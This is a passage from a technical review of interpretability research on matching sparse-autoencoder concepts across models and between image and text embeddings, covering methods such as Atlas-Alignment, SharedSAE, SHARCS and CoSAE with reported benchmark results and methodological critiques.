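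The losses were larger for images. A classifier for 1,000 ImageNet classes scored 79 with the vision transformer it was trained on, but 48 with a smaller one and 31 with RexNet, a convolutional network. A classifier for 20 broader classes from another dataset scored 92, 84 and 77 with the same three encoders. Relative representations therefore seem to transfer broad distinctions from one model to another better than fine ones.

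The coordinates also have no labels. A high value for anchor 40 means only that an input resembles the 40th example in some unspecified way. To transfer labels to a new model, researchers need a reference space whose coordinates stand for concepts.

### Mapping a language model into a labelled space

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use the latents of an existing sparse autoencoder as the shared concept space. This Concept Atlas comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, and a language model wrote the descriptions of its latents. To interpret another model, they run it and Gemma on the same sentences and fit a matrix T. Each row of T represents one of the new model's neurons as a combination of atlas latents.

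The method works for models with different tokenisers because it keeps only each neuron's or latent's highest activation in a sentence. This gives one number per sentence for every neuron and latent, however the sentence is tokenised, but it doesn't record which word caused that activation.

They compared five ways of fitting T.

- Covariance measures how much a neuron and a latent vary together.
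- Correlation does the same after putting all neurons and latents on a common scale.
- Linear regression predicts each neuron from all the latents at once.
- A simplified version of Semantic Lens, an earlier method, averages the atlas codes of the sentences that activate a neuron most.
- Orthogonal Procrustes minimises ‖Aₛ − A_cTᵀ‖², where Aₛ and A_c are the new model's and the atlas's activations, under the condition that the rows of T have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

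To look for a concept such as chess, a researcher marks the relevant atlas latents in a query vector and computes its cosine similarity with every row of T. The neurons with the highest similarities are the best candidates. The list of similarities can also serve as a direction for steering the model.

The table gives results for one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better in every column.

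| Map | Average precision | Retrieval (MRR) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.046 | 0.015 | 3.1 |
| Covariance | 0.23 | 0.16 | 19.8 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 30.5 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.03 | 5.2 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.18 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.97 | 42.6 |

Average precision measures whether a translated latent still ranks the right sentences first. Averaged over 100 random atlas latents, Procrustes scored 0.36 to 0.49 across the tested models, well above chance but far from perfect, so individual labels carry over only partly.

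The retrieval score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct neuron, so 0.97 means that the correct neuron almost always comes first. Puri and colleagues used 454 neurons with reliable descriptions, and their random baseline of 0.015 is the score for ranking 454 candidates at random. The layer has more than 13,000 neurons, and ranking all of them at random would score below 0.001. The test therefore shows that the map can tell well-described neurons apart, which is easier than finding one neuron in the whole layer.

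The steering experiment tested ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, at several strengths. GPT-4o mini judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The score is 100 × (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀), where r₀ is the share of continuations that expressed the concept without steering and r is the highest share at any strength. Steering five layers at once with Procrustes raised the score to 85.

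They also compared translated directions with directions computed inside Llama from 136 to 171 example texts per concept. Across five layers, the translated directions averaged 32 and those computed inside Llama averaged 38. However, the measure ignores the quality of the text. Their instructions to the judge give a text that mentions Paris and then counts through the years as an example of clearly expressing the concept.

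The method needs relatively little data. With 50,000 sentences instead of 500,000, Procrustes still had a retrieval score of 0.94, though with 1,000 it had only 0.36. Linear regression got worse with more data, falling from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences to 0.03 with 500,000. This suggests that its low score reflects how it was fitted more than a general weakness of linear maps.

Atlas-Alignment is post-hoc matching because the atlas exists before anyone examines the second model. Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing the atlas takes one to two orders of magnitude fewer resources than training and labelling a new autoencoder. However, the method can represent the new model's concepts only as combinations of Gemma's. If the new model has a concept that the atlas lacks, the method may describe it with the nearest available labels or miss it altogether. The atlas also comes from a single training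 run, and another run might have produced different latents.

### Training only the newcomer's part

Ognev and colleagues keep a separate encoder and dictionary for each model but leave the existing ones unchanged when they add a new model. Their method, SharedSAE, selects latents jointly, as SPARC does, after scaling each model's scores so that no model dominates. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone, which prepares each encoder for use without the others. To add a new model, they train only its encoder, dictionary and offsets, using the original models' selected latents as a guide.

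They tested this by leaving out each of four language models in turn, training on the other three and then adding the fourth. When the added models selected latents alone, they explained on average 98% as much variance as a separately trained autoencoder did. Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from those of the original four, reached 97%, but only 43% when its training omitted the steps in which it selected latents alone. Adding one of the four models took 45 to 49 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about four hours for training the original four together.

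The team also tried a linear alignment in the style of Atlas-Alignment on the same frozen dictionary. For a left-out Gemma model, it explained only 69% as much variance as a separate autoencoder, compared with 98% for the trained encoder and dictionary. The difference was much smaller for the latents' values, whose median correlation with the original models was 0.72 with linear alignment and 0.79 with training. A simple linear map may be good enough for reusing labels, even though it reconstructs activations poorly.

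SharedSAE, like USAE and SPARC, aligns only the index of a concept and leaves each model with its own vector, so Zhu and Luo's objection applies to it too. The separate vectors don't matter to someone who wants to reuse descriptions, because each description is attached to the index.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) followed the same plan with a shared space that is not sparse. They trained the space on four language models, froze it, and added OLMo-2-7B by training only two linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it. They trained classifiers for nine properties of text, such as toxicity and sentiment, on the original four models only. The classifiers scored 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

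These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate to a reference model and checked how often it picked out the matching text among 4,096. They kept only the candidates that scored at least 90%, and all the others scored 5% or less. So some language models align easily while others hardly align at all, at least with this reference model and a linear map. Researchers who want to transfer labels to a new model should run a test like this first.

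### Explaining one model's features with another's verbaliser

Besides labels, researchers might reuse a verbaliser, which is a language model trained to turn an internal vector into a written description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses adapters to map dictionary vectors from models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters into the space of a 27-billion-parameter model, whose verbaliser then describes them. For the 1-billion-parameter model, these descriptions were better than those from its own verbaliser on all three test sets. There was no gain for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose own verbaliser was already better.

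An informal experiment in 2026 tried this between unrelated model families, using verbalisers that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B. The experimenter fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's using 1,000 sentences, with a fifth held out for testing, and then used the Gemma verbaliser to describe 45 features from a Qwen autoencoder.

Each description resembled the Qwen verbaliser's description of the same feature more than its descriptions of other features. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.16, or 0.21 when the experimenter mixed an average Gemma activation into each vector. Orthogonal Procrustes did worse than the regression here, the reverse of the result in *Atlas-Alignment*.

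This is weak evidence that verbalisers work across model families in general, because the test used only one pair of models, 45 chosen features and an automatic measure of text similarity. In one error, the Gemma verbaliser described a Qwen feature for food and recipes as a feature for preparing mushrooms. The description was plausible, and only comparison with the output of Qwen's own verbaliser and the feature's existing label showed that it was too narrow.

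## Shared concepts across images and text

Concepts are harder to match between an image model and a text model than between two image models, partly because a caption leaves out most of what its photograph contains. Suppose an image model has a latent for umbrellas that activates on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and a text model has a latent that activates whenever a caption mentions an umbrella. If only 20 of those 100 photographs have captions that mention one, the two latents correlate at about 0.45, even though each detects umbrellas perfectly in its own input.

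Captions also provide fewer pairs of activations. If two image models each divide a photograph into 256 patches, 1,000 photographs give 256,000 pairs. With captions, the same photographs give only 1,000, because the words don't line up with particular patches. If nearly every dog in the collection is on a leash, a latent for dogs and one for leashes are active on nearly the same photographs, so separating them mostly requires comparing patches.

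A third difficulty arises even in models built to connect the two modalities. CLIP gives images and captions embeddings of the same length and is trained to bring matching ones together. But Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, describe image and text embeddings as occupying separate cone-shaped regions of the common space. Because of this separation, called the modality gap, an embedding's position depends on whether it came from an image or a text, as well as on its content.

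### How SHARCS learns a shared space

*SHARCS* (Dominici, Magister and colleagues, 2023), one of the earlier methods criticized in the SPARC paper, avoids the gap by training its own common space. This space is built into a classifier that takes two kinds of data at once.

Each modality has its own encoder (for images, a convolutional network, for example) that produces local concepts with values between 0 and 1. The encoder rescales each value against the other items in the training batch, so a concept has a high value only for items that stand out. A second small network for each modality maps the local concepts to shared concepts, also between 0 and 1. The classifier then predicts a label from the shared concepts of both modalities.

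The loss is

L = T(y, ŷ) + (λ/|M|) Σ ‖sᵢ − s_q‖

where T is the classification error, sᵢ and s_q are the shared concepts of the same item in modalities i and q, and M is the set of modality pairs being compared. The second term pulls paired items together. On its own, it would be zero if every input had identical shared concepts, but the classifier would then have nothing to work with, and T would be high.

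Dominici and colleagues offer three ways to train the parts. The first is to train them all together. The other two train the local encoders first, either on labels for their own modality or on the joint task without a shared space, and then freeze those encoders while training the shared space.

### Tests on digits and simple scenes

Two of the four tests are the most relevant here. The first uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. SHARCS receives one digit as an image and another as a superpixel graph, which represents a picture as a network of small regions, and has to predict their sum. The second test, the only one that pairs images with text, uses CLEVR, a generator of artificial scenes. Each image contains one object, and SHARCS has to decide whether a caption correctly gives the object's shape, size, colour and material.

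The table compares SHARCS with a classifier without concepts, one with local concepts but no shared space, and one based on the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues. Completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree given only the cluster of concepts each input belongs to.

| Method | Digit sum, accuracy | Digit sum, completeness | CLEVR, accuracy | CLEVR, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
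| No concepts | 86.6% | – | 59.5% | – |
| Local concepts only | 88.2% | 57.0% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Relative representations | 80.4% | – | 48.7% | – |
| SHARCS | 89.6% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 78.5% |

The shared space barely changes accuracy but makes the clusters much more informative.

Dominici and colleagues also report that SHARCS works when a modality is missing. It substitutes the training example of the missing modality whose shared concepts are closest. On CLEVR, its accuracy was about 93% with either modality missing, higher than the 90.2% with both present. The set-up could explain this difference. The researchers supplied the missing input in the other modality, so a missing caption became a second image showing the object the caption described. No information was lost, and comparing two images may well be easier than comparing an image with a caption.

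A more direct test used an object in one modality to retrieve an object in the other, and checked which attributes matched. Depending on the direction of retrieval, colour matched 28% to 30% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing among eight colours. Shape matched 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Material matched only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

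The task may explain the result for material. If the incorrect captions described random objects, the classifier could answer about 98% of the questions from shape and colour alone, so learning material would barely improve its accuracy. CLEVR also avoids incomplete captions, since four attributes describe nearly everything that varies in the image.

### Whether the criticism fits SHARCS

The SPARC paper's criticism about modality-specific heuristics does not fit SHARCS well. SHARCS uses different encoders for different modalities, but a researcher can replace an image encoder with a text encoder without changing anything else. USAE and SPARC also have a separate encoder for each source.

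The criticism that SHARCS is post-hoc is slightly better founded, because both tests above used versions that freeze the local concepts before training the shared space. But SHARCS learns new shared concepts by gradient descent, with a loss that acts on both modalities at once, rather than pairing concepts that were already learned.

SHARCS needs labels, and it learns the concepts that help predict them, whereas USAE and SPARC need only activations. It also needs many pairs. In the digit test, each training step applied the distance term to a random 10% of the batch, but the sample changed at every step, so about 79% of the items would have been used at least once over 15 passes through the data. The shared spaces in the two tests had only 12 and 24 dimensions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether SHARCS could find thousands of concepts in a large model.

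### One concept, two latents

CLIP's common space seems to allow the simpler approach of training one ordinary sparse autoencoder on image and text embeddings together. A latent for dogs could then activate for both photographs of dogs and captions that mention them. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried this on four vision-language models, using about 600,000 embeddings from COCO. For each latent, they calculated a modality score, which is its average value on images divided by the sum of its average values on images and on text. A score of 1 means the latent activates only for images, 0 means only for text, and 0.5 means equally for both on average.

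Almost all the latents activated for only one modality. In this pattern, called the modality split, the autoencoder uses one latent for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions. Someone who looked only at which latents activated would conclude that images and text have almost no concepts in common.

The directions of the latents suggest otherwise. Many were nearly perpendicular to the part of the space that separates images from text, so they mostly represent content, even though they activate for only one modality. To find image and text latents that work together, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For latents i and j it is

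Bᵢⱼ = average of (zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where z is a latent's value and d its dictionary vector. The score is high when the two latents are active on matching pairs and point in similar directions.

The Bridge Score is better at finding the latents that contribute most to the match between images and captions than at finding latents with the same meaning. Suppose latents always have a value of 1 when active. If one latent is active on half of all images and another is independently active on half of all captions, their average product is 0.25. Two rare latents that are active on exactly the same 1% of pairs have an average product of 0.01. If the angle between the two latents' directions is the same in both cases, the unrelated pair scores 25 times higher, even though its correlation is 0 and the rare pair's is 1. The score also falls when two latents for the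 same concept point in different directions, which is common.

### The same concept in different directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that differing directions cause the modality split. In their model, an image embedding x and its caption's embedding y have the same code z but different dictionaries:

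x = Φz and y = Ψz

Column i of Φ is the direction of concept i in images, and column i of Ψ is its direction in text. If the two differ, the concept shows cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

Lee and colleagues trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings for each of four vision-language models. They correlated every image latent with every text latent over matching image-text pairs, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the directions of latents that correlated well. More strongly correlated latents had more similar directions, but the distances did not approach zero, even for correlations above 0.8. One pair of latents that responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

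Some of that distance could come from the autoencoders, since two runs on the same embeddings also learn different directions. Lee and colleagues' comparison has no baseline for this, but Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a rough one. They trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different seeds. Across runs, the average similarity was 0.92 (a distance of 0.08) for the 512 most active latents, but only 0.16 for all 4,096. Training noise is therefore unlikely to explain a distance of 0.42 between common latents, but it could easily explain one that large between rare latents.

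Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies heterogeneity in at least one concept. The proof assumes that an image and its caption have the same code, which is generally false. For example, if a photograph's embedding combines perpendicular "dog" and "grass" directions equally and the caption mentions only the dog, the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.71 even if "dog" has the same direction in both modalities. The measured directions are therefore better evidence for heterogeneity than the proof.

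### Why aligning the activations is not enough

If a concept has one direction for images and another for text, an autoencoder with enough latents reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each direction its own latent. Accurate reconstruction therefore splits the concept by modality. With too few latents, some directions have to share one, but those that share are the ones separated by small angles, whether or not they represent the same concept.

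Two recent methods add a loss term that encourages using the same latents in both modalities. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli use a group-sparse penalty, which sums √(a² + b²) over the latents, where a and b are a latent's values for an image and its caption. If the image and caption each activate a latent with a value of 3, the penalty is √18, or about 4.2, when they share the latent and 3 + 3 = 6 when they use separate ones. The second method comes from Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), who assume in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that a truly shared concept has the same average energy in both modalities. Lee and colleagues implement this as a reward for overlap between the two codes.

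Both terms can move a concept into one latent, but that latent still has only one dictionary vector. Lee and colleagues show that, for a single concept whose two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, the best compromise lies halfway between them and loses a share

(1 − ρ)/2

of the concept's squared strength in each modality. At ρ = 0.5 the loss is a quarter. If the alignment term has too little weight, the two latents stay separate. If the group-sparse penalty has too much, neither latent activates at all.

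In practice, the loss in reconstruction quality can be small. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that their term does not harm reconstruction, and Lee and colleagues found that adding it raised the error on COCO only from 0.090 to 0.091. However, it did not improve retrieval.

### Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards

As an alternative, Lee and colleagues match latents post hoc. They train one autoencoder per modality, correlate the image latents with the text latents over matching images and captions, and use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one. They then renumber the text latents to match the image latents. Renumbering leaves every direction unchanged, so it can't worsen reconstruction.

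The first test compared a single autoencoder for both modalities with a separate one for each, using artificial embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts and 512 more specific to each modality. The single autoencoder often merged a concept's two directions, one per modality, when they were close but not identical, which increased its errors. When the directions were identical, it did better than separate autoencoders of half the size. So separate training helps only if the directions differ.

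The main test used 2.8 million captioned images and embeddings from a small version of CLIP. All methods had the same total number of parameters and 32 active latents per input. The retrieval score is the percentage of COCO queries for which the correct match ranked first. Classification means assigning each ImageNet photograph to one of 1,000 classes by comparing its code with the codes of text.

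| Method | Error on COCO | Image to caption | Caption to image | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, energy alignment | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

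Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores of the best shared autoencoder. It improved reconstruction much less, by about 15% over the group-sparse version but only 1% over the plain shared autoencoder.

Lee and colleagues also tested steering with the 80 object categories in COCO. For each category, they found the text latent most associated with captions that mention it, added the matched image latent's direction to the embeddings of photographs without that object, and retrieved the photographs nearest to the result. Post-hoc matching retrieved photographs of the target object more reliably than the shared autoencoders did. The modality split probably explains part of this difference, because a text-only latent in a shared autoencoder supplies a text direction, which may be wrong for images.

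The advantage depends on the model and the task. The next table compares matched autoencoders with the best result from any of the three shared ones.

| Embeddings | Image to caption, matched | Image to caption, best shared | Classification, matched | Classification, best shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 16.0% | 7.1% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP, large | 22.6% | 18.2% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 21.0% | 10.1% | 29.2% | 34.3% |
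| OpenCLIP, large | 27.4% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 53.9% |

With the large OpenCLIP model, the retrieval advantage almost disappears, and even the plain shared autoencoder classifies better, at 50.9%. The number of active latents also affects the results. With 64 active latents instead of 32 on the small CLIP model, the group-sparse version was slightly ahead in retrieving captions (11.8% to 11.2%) and far ahead in classification (33.0% to 19.3%).

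Many ImageNet classes are narrow categories, such as individual dog breeds, that captions rarely name. This may help explain the weaker classification, because latents that rarely activate together are hard to match by correlation. Lee and colleagues warn that their matching may be less accurate when images and captions correspond only loosely.

### What this means for joint training

These results are the most direct support for post-hoc matching, because they compare it with joint training using the same embeddings and number of parameters. But every joint method tested has a single dictionary for both modalities. USAE and SPARC have one for each source, so they don't have to compromise between directions. Their drawbacks have other causes, such as SPARC's requirement that all streams use the same latents.

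Comparing published scores can't settle the matter. SPARC scores much higher at retrieving COCO captions, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained that version on COCO itself, while Lee and colleagues trained on a different dataset. A fair test would train SPARC and a pair of separate autoencoders on the same CLIP embeddings and encode each modality alone at test time.

*SCoCCA* (2026) is another joint method that doesn't require identical directions. It uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which SVCCA also uses, to find pairs of image and text directions that correlate strongly. It then builds a concept dictionary from the image directions and describes each image as a sparse combination of the dictionary's vectors. CCA yields at most one pair of directions per embedding dimension, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can't produce thousands of concepts from an embedding with a few hundred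 dimensions. The experiments use CLIP and 500 ImageNet classes.

### Adding structure to the image side

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) keep one dictionary instead of training separate ones. They try to make its image concepts cleaner, hoping that this will also improve its text concepts. They use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that processes image patches and text tokens together, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for CLIP.

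The structured autoencoder first groups an image's patches into regions, using the model's attention between patches and the distance between them. It then adds two penalties to the usual loss. For each region, both penalties start with the square root of the number of patches on which a given latent is active.

- The exclusive penalty squares the sum of these roots over all regions. A latent active on four patches of one region costs (√4)² = 4, while a latent active on two patches in each of two regions costs (√2 + √2)² = 8. This favours latents that keep to one region.
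- The group penalty adds up the roots over all latents in a region. If four patches all use the same latent, the cost is √4 = 2, but if each uses a different one, the cost is 4. This favours regions with few latents.

Neither penalty applies to text. In layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The increase is encouraging but unsurprising, since the same grouping method produced the regions used for the penalties.

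To check consistency across modalities, the team had language models summarise the image regions and the text that activated each latent, then judge whether the two summaries agreed. They call a latent multimodal if it has a clear summary for both images and text. The last two columns below show the share of all describable latents that are both multimodal and consistent, calculated by multiplying the other figures.

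| Layer | Multimodal, ordinary | Multimodal, structured | Consistent among these, ordinary | Consistent among these, structured | Both, ordinary | Both, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 40.4% | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

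Liao and colleagues emphasise that consistency among multimodal latents rose in every layer. But there were fewer multimodal latents, so the share of latents with a consistent meaning in both modalities fell in three of the four layers.

The structured autoencoder may therefore have improved its averages partly by turning poorly matched multimodal latents into image-only ones. The scores for how coherent each latent's image inputs are fit this explanation, since in layers 10, 15 and 20 they rose for multimodal latents but fell for image-only ones. Training with and without the penalties produces different dictionaries, so the same latents can't be followed in both runs, but matching latents between the runs would show whether the penalties improve shared concepts or mostly remove them.

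## Whether aligned features are the same concept

Two features can activate on the same inputs and still represent different concepts, as with the supposed tongue neurons in *Rosetta Neurons*. A simplified version of that case shows why a high correlation between two features doesn't establish that they represent the same concept.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs show a dog with its mouth open. The tongue is visible in 95 of those 100, and the other 900 show neither a tongue nor an open mouth. One network has a latent that detects tongues perfectly, and another has a latent that detects open mouths perfectly. The two latents correlate at 0.97, high enough to pass any of the usual cutoffs. More photographs of the same kind would not lower the correlation.

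Photographs that activate only one of the two features would show that they represent different concepts. Adding 100 photographs of dogs holding a ball that hides the tongue lowers the correlation to 0.65. Adding another 100 of dogs with the tip of the tongue poking out of a closed mouth lowers it to 0.38. Among the 200 new photographs alone, the correlation is −1. If both features detected tongues, their correlation would stay at 1 throughout.

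If such photographs are hard to find, a researcher can edit existing ones. Painting out the tongue while leaving the mouth open should stop the tongue latent from activating and leave the mouth latent unchanged. Any edit might change a network's activations, so the researcher should also paint over a patch of the same size elsewhere on the dog for comparison.

The researcher can also remove each latent and check whether its network gets worse at recognising tongues or open mouths. The classifiers for this test have to learn from photographs in which tongues and open mouths don't always appear together. Otherwise the tongue classifier might rely on open mouths.

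### Translation and concept consistency

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers call "alignment". The first, latent alignment, holds when swapping one model's dictionary for another's turns the first model's activations into the second's. The paper also calls this translation, which is a clearer name because "latent" here refers to the activation space, not to a position in a code. The second, concept consistency, holds when both models recover views of one underlying concept space.

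Let xᵢ be model i's activation for an input, Eᵢ its encoder and Dᵢ its decoder. The properties are then

- reconstruction: Dᵢ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) = xᵢ
- translation: Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) = xⱼ
- concept consistency: Eᵢ(xᵢ) = Eⱼ(xⱼ)

Translation and consistency also have weaker, distributional versions, which compare the two sides over a whole dataset instead of input by input. These don't need paired inputs, but they are easy to satisfy by accident. Suppose latent 12 responds to dogs in one model and cars in the other. If it activates on 10% of photographs in each model and takes the same values equally often, its distributions match even if it never activates on the same photograph in both.

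If reconstruction is perfect, consistency implies translation, because when the two models' codes are equal, model j's decoder turns either one into xⱼ. Translation implies consistency only if the decoder never turns two different codes into the same activation. A sparse autoencoder's decoder can do this, since the autoencoder has more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, each model's dictionary might contain its dog vector twice, at latents 12 and 40. If one encoder uses latent 12 for dogs and the other uses latent 40, translation works perfectly, but the two codes for a dog share no active latent.

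Dhimoila and colleagues suggest how training could produce this inconsistency. Two autoencoders first learn the same feature at different positions, and then each decoder copies the feature to the other's position to reduce the translation error. After that, nothing pushes the encoders to agree. This explanation requires decoders to learn from other models' codes. The published USAE procedure does not allow that, so any inconsistency in USAE may have a different cause.

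In a purely linear version without sparsity, training for either property leads to the same encoders as canonical correlation analysis, provided the codes have a fixed scale.

### Training for one property and claiming the other

Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether one property leads to the other by training autoencoders on ImageNet activations from ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP with different combinations of loss terms. They measured the results with their own benchmark, InterVenchA.

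Its consistency score measures how well concepts transfer between the two models' codes. One test trains a classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from a few of one model's latents, then applies the same weights to the other model's codes. Two others find the latents that matter for certain classes or attributes in one model, set the same latents to zero in the other, and check that performance drops mainly on those classes or attributes. The translation score repeats these tests with dictionary vectors in activation space and adds two measures of cross-reconstruction. A third score, extraction, measures how well each autoencoder describes its own model.

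| Terms added to reconstruction | Extraction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, distributional versions only | 0.893 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Both, distributional versions plus 1 in 1,000 pairs | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

Training for consistency or translation alone did not reliably produce the other. On artificial data with known concepts, training for consistency gave high scores on both, but training for translation gave 0.99 for translation and 0.00 for consistency.

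This matters for USAE because it is trained for translation but is presented as finding universal concepts. In the same benchmark, USAE scored 0.731 for translation and 0.435 for consistency, so the claim about concepts has some support, but less than the claim about translation. The framework treats USAE as equivalent to the second row of the table, but USAE's consistency was twice that of the second row, so training details other than the loss must also matter.

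Crosscoders have the opposite problem. Their consistency was 0.794 when they computed the code from all models together, but 0.000 when each encoder had to produce a code alone. The test is harsh because the encoders never work alone during training, but it shows that a common code need not be recoverable from either model separately. The comparison leaves out SPARC, which trains for translation and partly enforces consistency by making all streams use the same latents, though the latents' values can differ.

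The last row of the table is the team's own method, CoSAE. It needed only about 1,200 matched pairs out of 1.2 million photographs, and its consistency was higher than when every pair was matched. However, the fully matched version lacked the distributional terms, so the number of pairs was not the only difference. The "unpaired" activations came from the same photographs in shuffled order, and two collections from different sources would not have such similar distributions. CoSAE's small lead over USAE in translation is doubtful because the paper's appendix gives 0.732 instead of 0.738.

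For image and caption embeddings, the same recipe reached only 0.51 for translation and 0.55 for consistency.

Dhimoila and colleagues also tested cycle consistency, a common substitute for paired data. It requires that an activation be recovered after translation into another model and back. A translation can pass this test even if it maps dogs to cars, as long as the reverse translation maps cars to dogs. Autoencoders with no loss term linking the models had a cycle R² of 0.56, while those trained for translation had only 0.12.

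Even true concept consistency would not show whether the two latents in the tongue example represent the same concept. The tongue and mouth latents agree on 995 of the original 1,000 photographs, so their codes would be consistent almost everywhere. The framework also assumes that a shared, sparse concept space exists, so it can't test that assumption.

### What each kind of evidence could miss

The table applies the main kinds of evidence to the tongue and mouth latents in the original collection.

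| Evidence | Result | What else it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.97, a match | differences on inputs that the collection lacks, or in how the networks use the latents |
| Overlap of label profiles | a perfect match if the labels stop at "dog" | any distinction without a label |
| Cross-reconstruction | one latent explains 94% of the other's variance | rare or weak concepts, which add little to the total error |
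| Editing images | no match | concepts that nobody can describe well enough to edit |
| Removing latents | no match, if the test can tell tongues from mouths | concepts that other latents also carry |

Interventions are the strongest evidence here, but researchers have rarely used them to check matches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did so for autoencoders that describe the same vision model but started from different seeds. Li matched latents by the direction of their dictionary vectors. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the model's output. Removing the match instead gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

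Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ≤ 0.25 Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of new images. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second autoencoder had random dictionary vectors.

Direction alone is not enough to pass. The same error, measured where the latents are removed, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails. Predictions from this formula were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, so researchers can screen matches cheaply before running the full test.

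Li could subtract one change from the other because both occurred in the same model's output. The outputs of DINOv2 and SigLIP do not share coordinates. Comparing interventions across models therefore requires a shared task, such as the classification tests in InterVenchA.

A latent can also match a feature's direction but never activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network with known features and matched 22 of them to latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 latents never activated when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 never did. Removing some of these latents had no effect, but adding their direction to the activations still steered the output, so the same match can fail a removal test and pass a steering test. Bal also checked a GPT-2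 autoencoder and found that one of seven matched features was inactive, but this sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

Interventions also need controls. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing edits that should change nothing and edits of equal size in other directions, using replacement values that occur naturally, and checking for unintended effects.

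### Built-in agreement and null baselines

A high score is weak evidence if training would produce it anyway. SPARC chooses the same latent positions for every stream, so its latents would mostly activate together even if it were trained on photographs with the wrong captions. Low cross-reconstruction error is more informative, but SPARC and USAE are also trained partly to reduce it. This loss is a squared error, which rewards correlation, although Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues write that it promotes shared meaning "rather than mere statistical correlation". In the original collection, for example, a decoder that treated tongues and open mouths as one concept would have very little error to correct.

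Evidence that aligned features are the same concept is better when it comes from a task the method was not trained on. The classifier and removal tests in InterVenchA are therefore more convincing than its cross-reconstruction measures, which closely resemble the training loss of USAE and CoSAE.

Any score also needs a null baseline, the score that unrelated features would get. The simplest way to find it is to shuffle the pairs and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best partner. If the values followed a normal distribution, the best of 6,144 unrelated latents would have a correlation of about 0.36 by chance with 100 inputs, and about 0.04 with 10,000.

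If two latents each activate on 3 of 10,000 photographs, with the same strength each time, sharing one photograph gives them a correlation of 0.33. The baseline for rare latents should therefore be stricter, using only latents that activate about as often as they do. Activation frequency also matters for stability between training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts its predictors as useful only if they improve on activation frequency alone.

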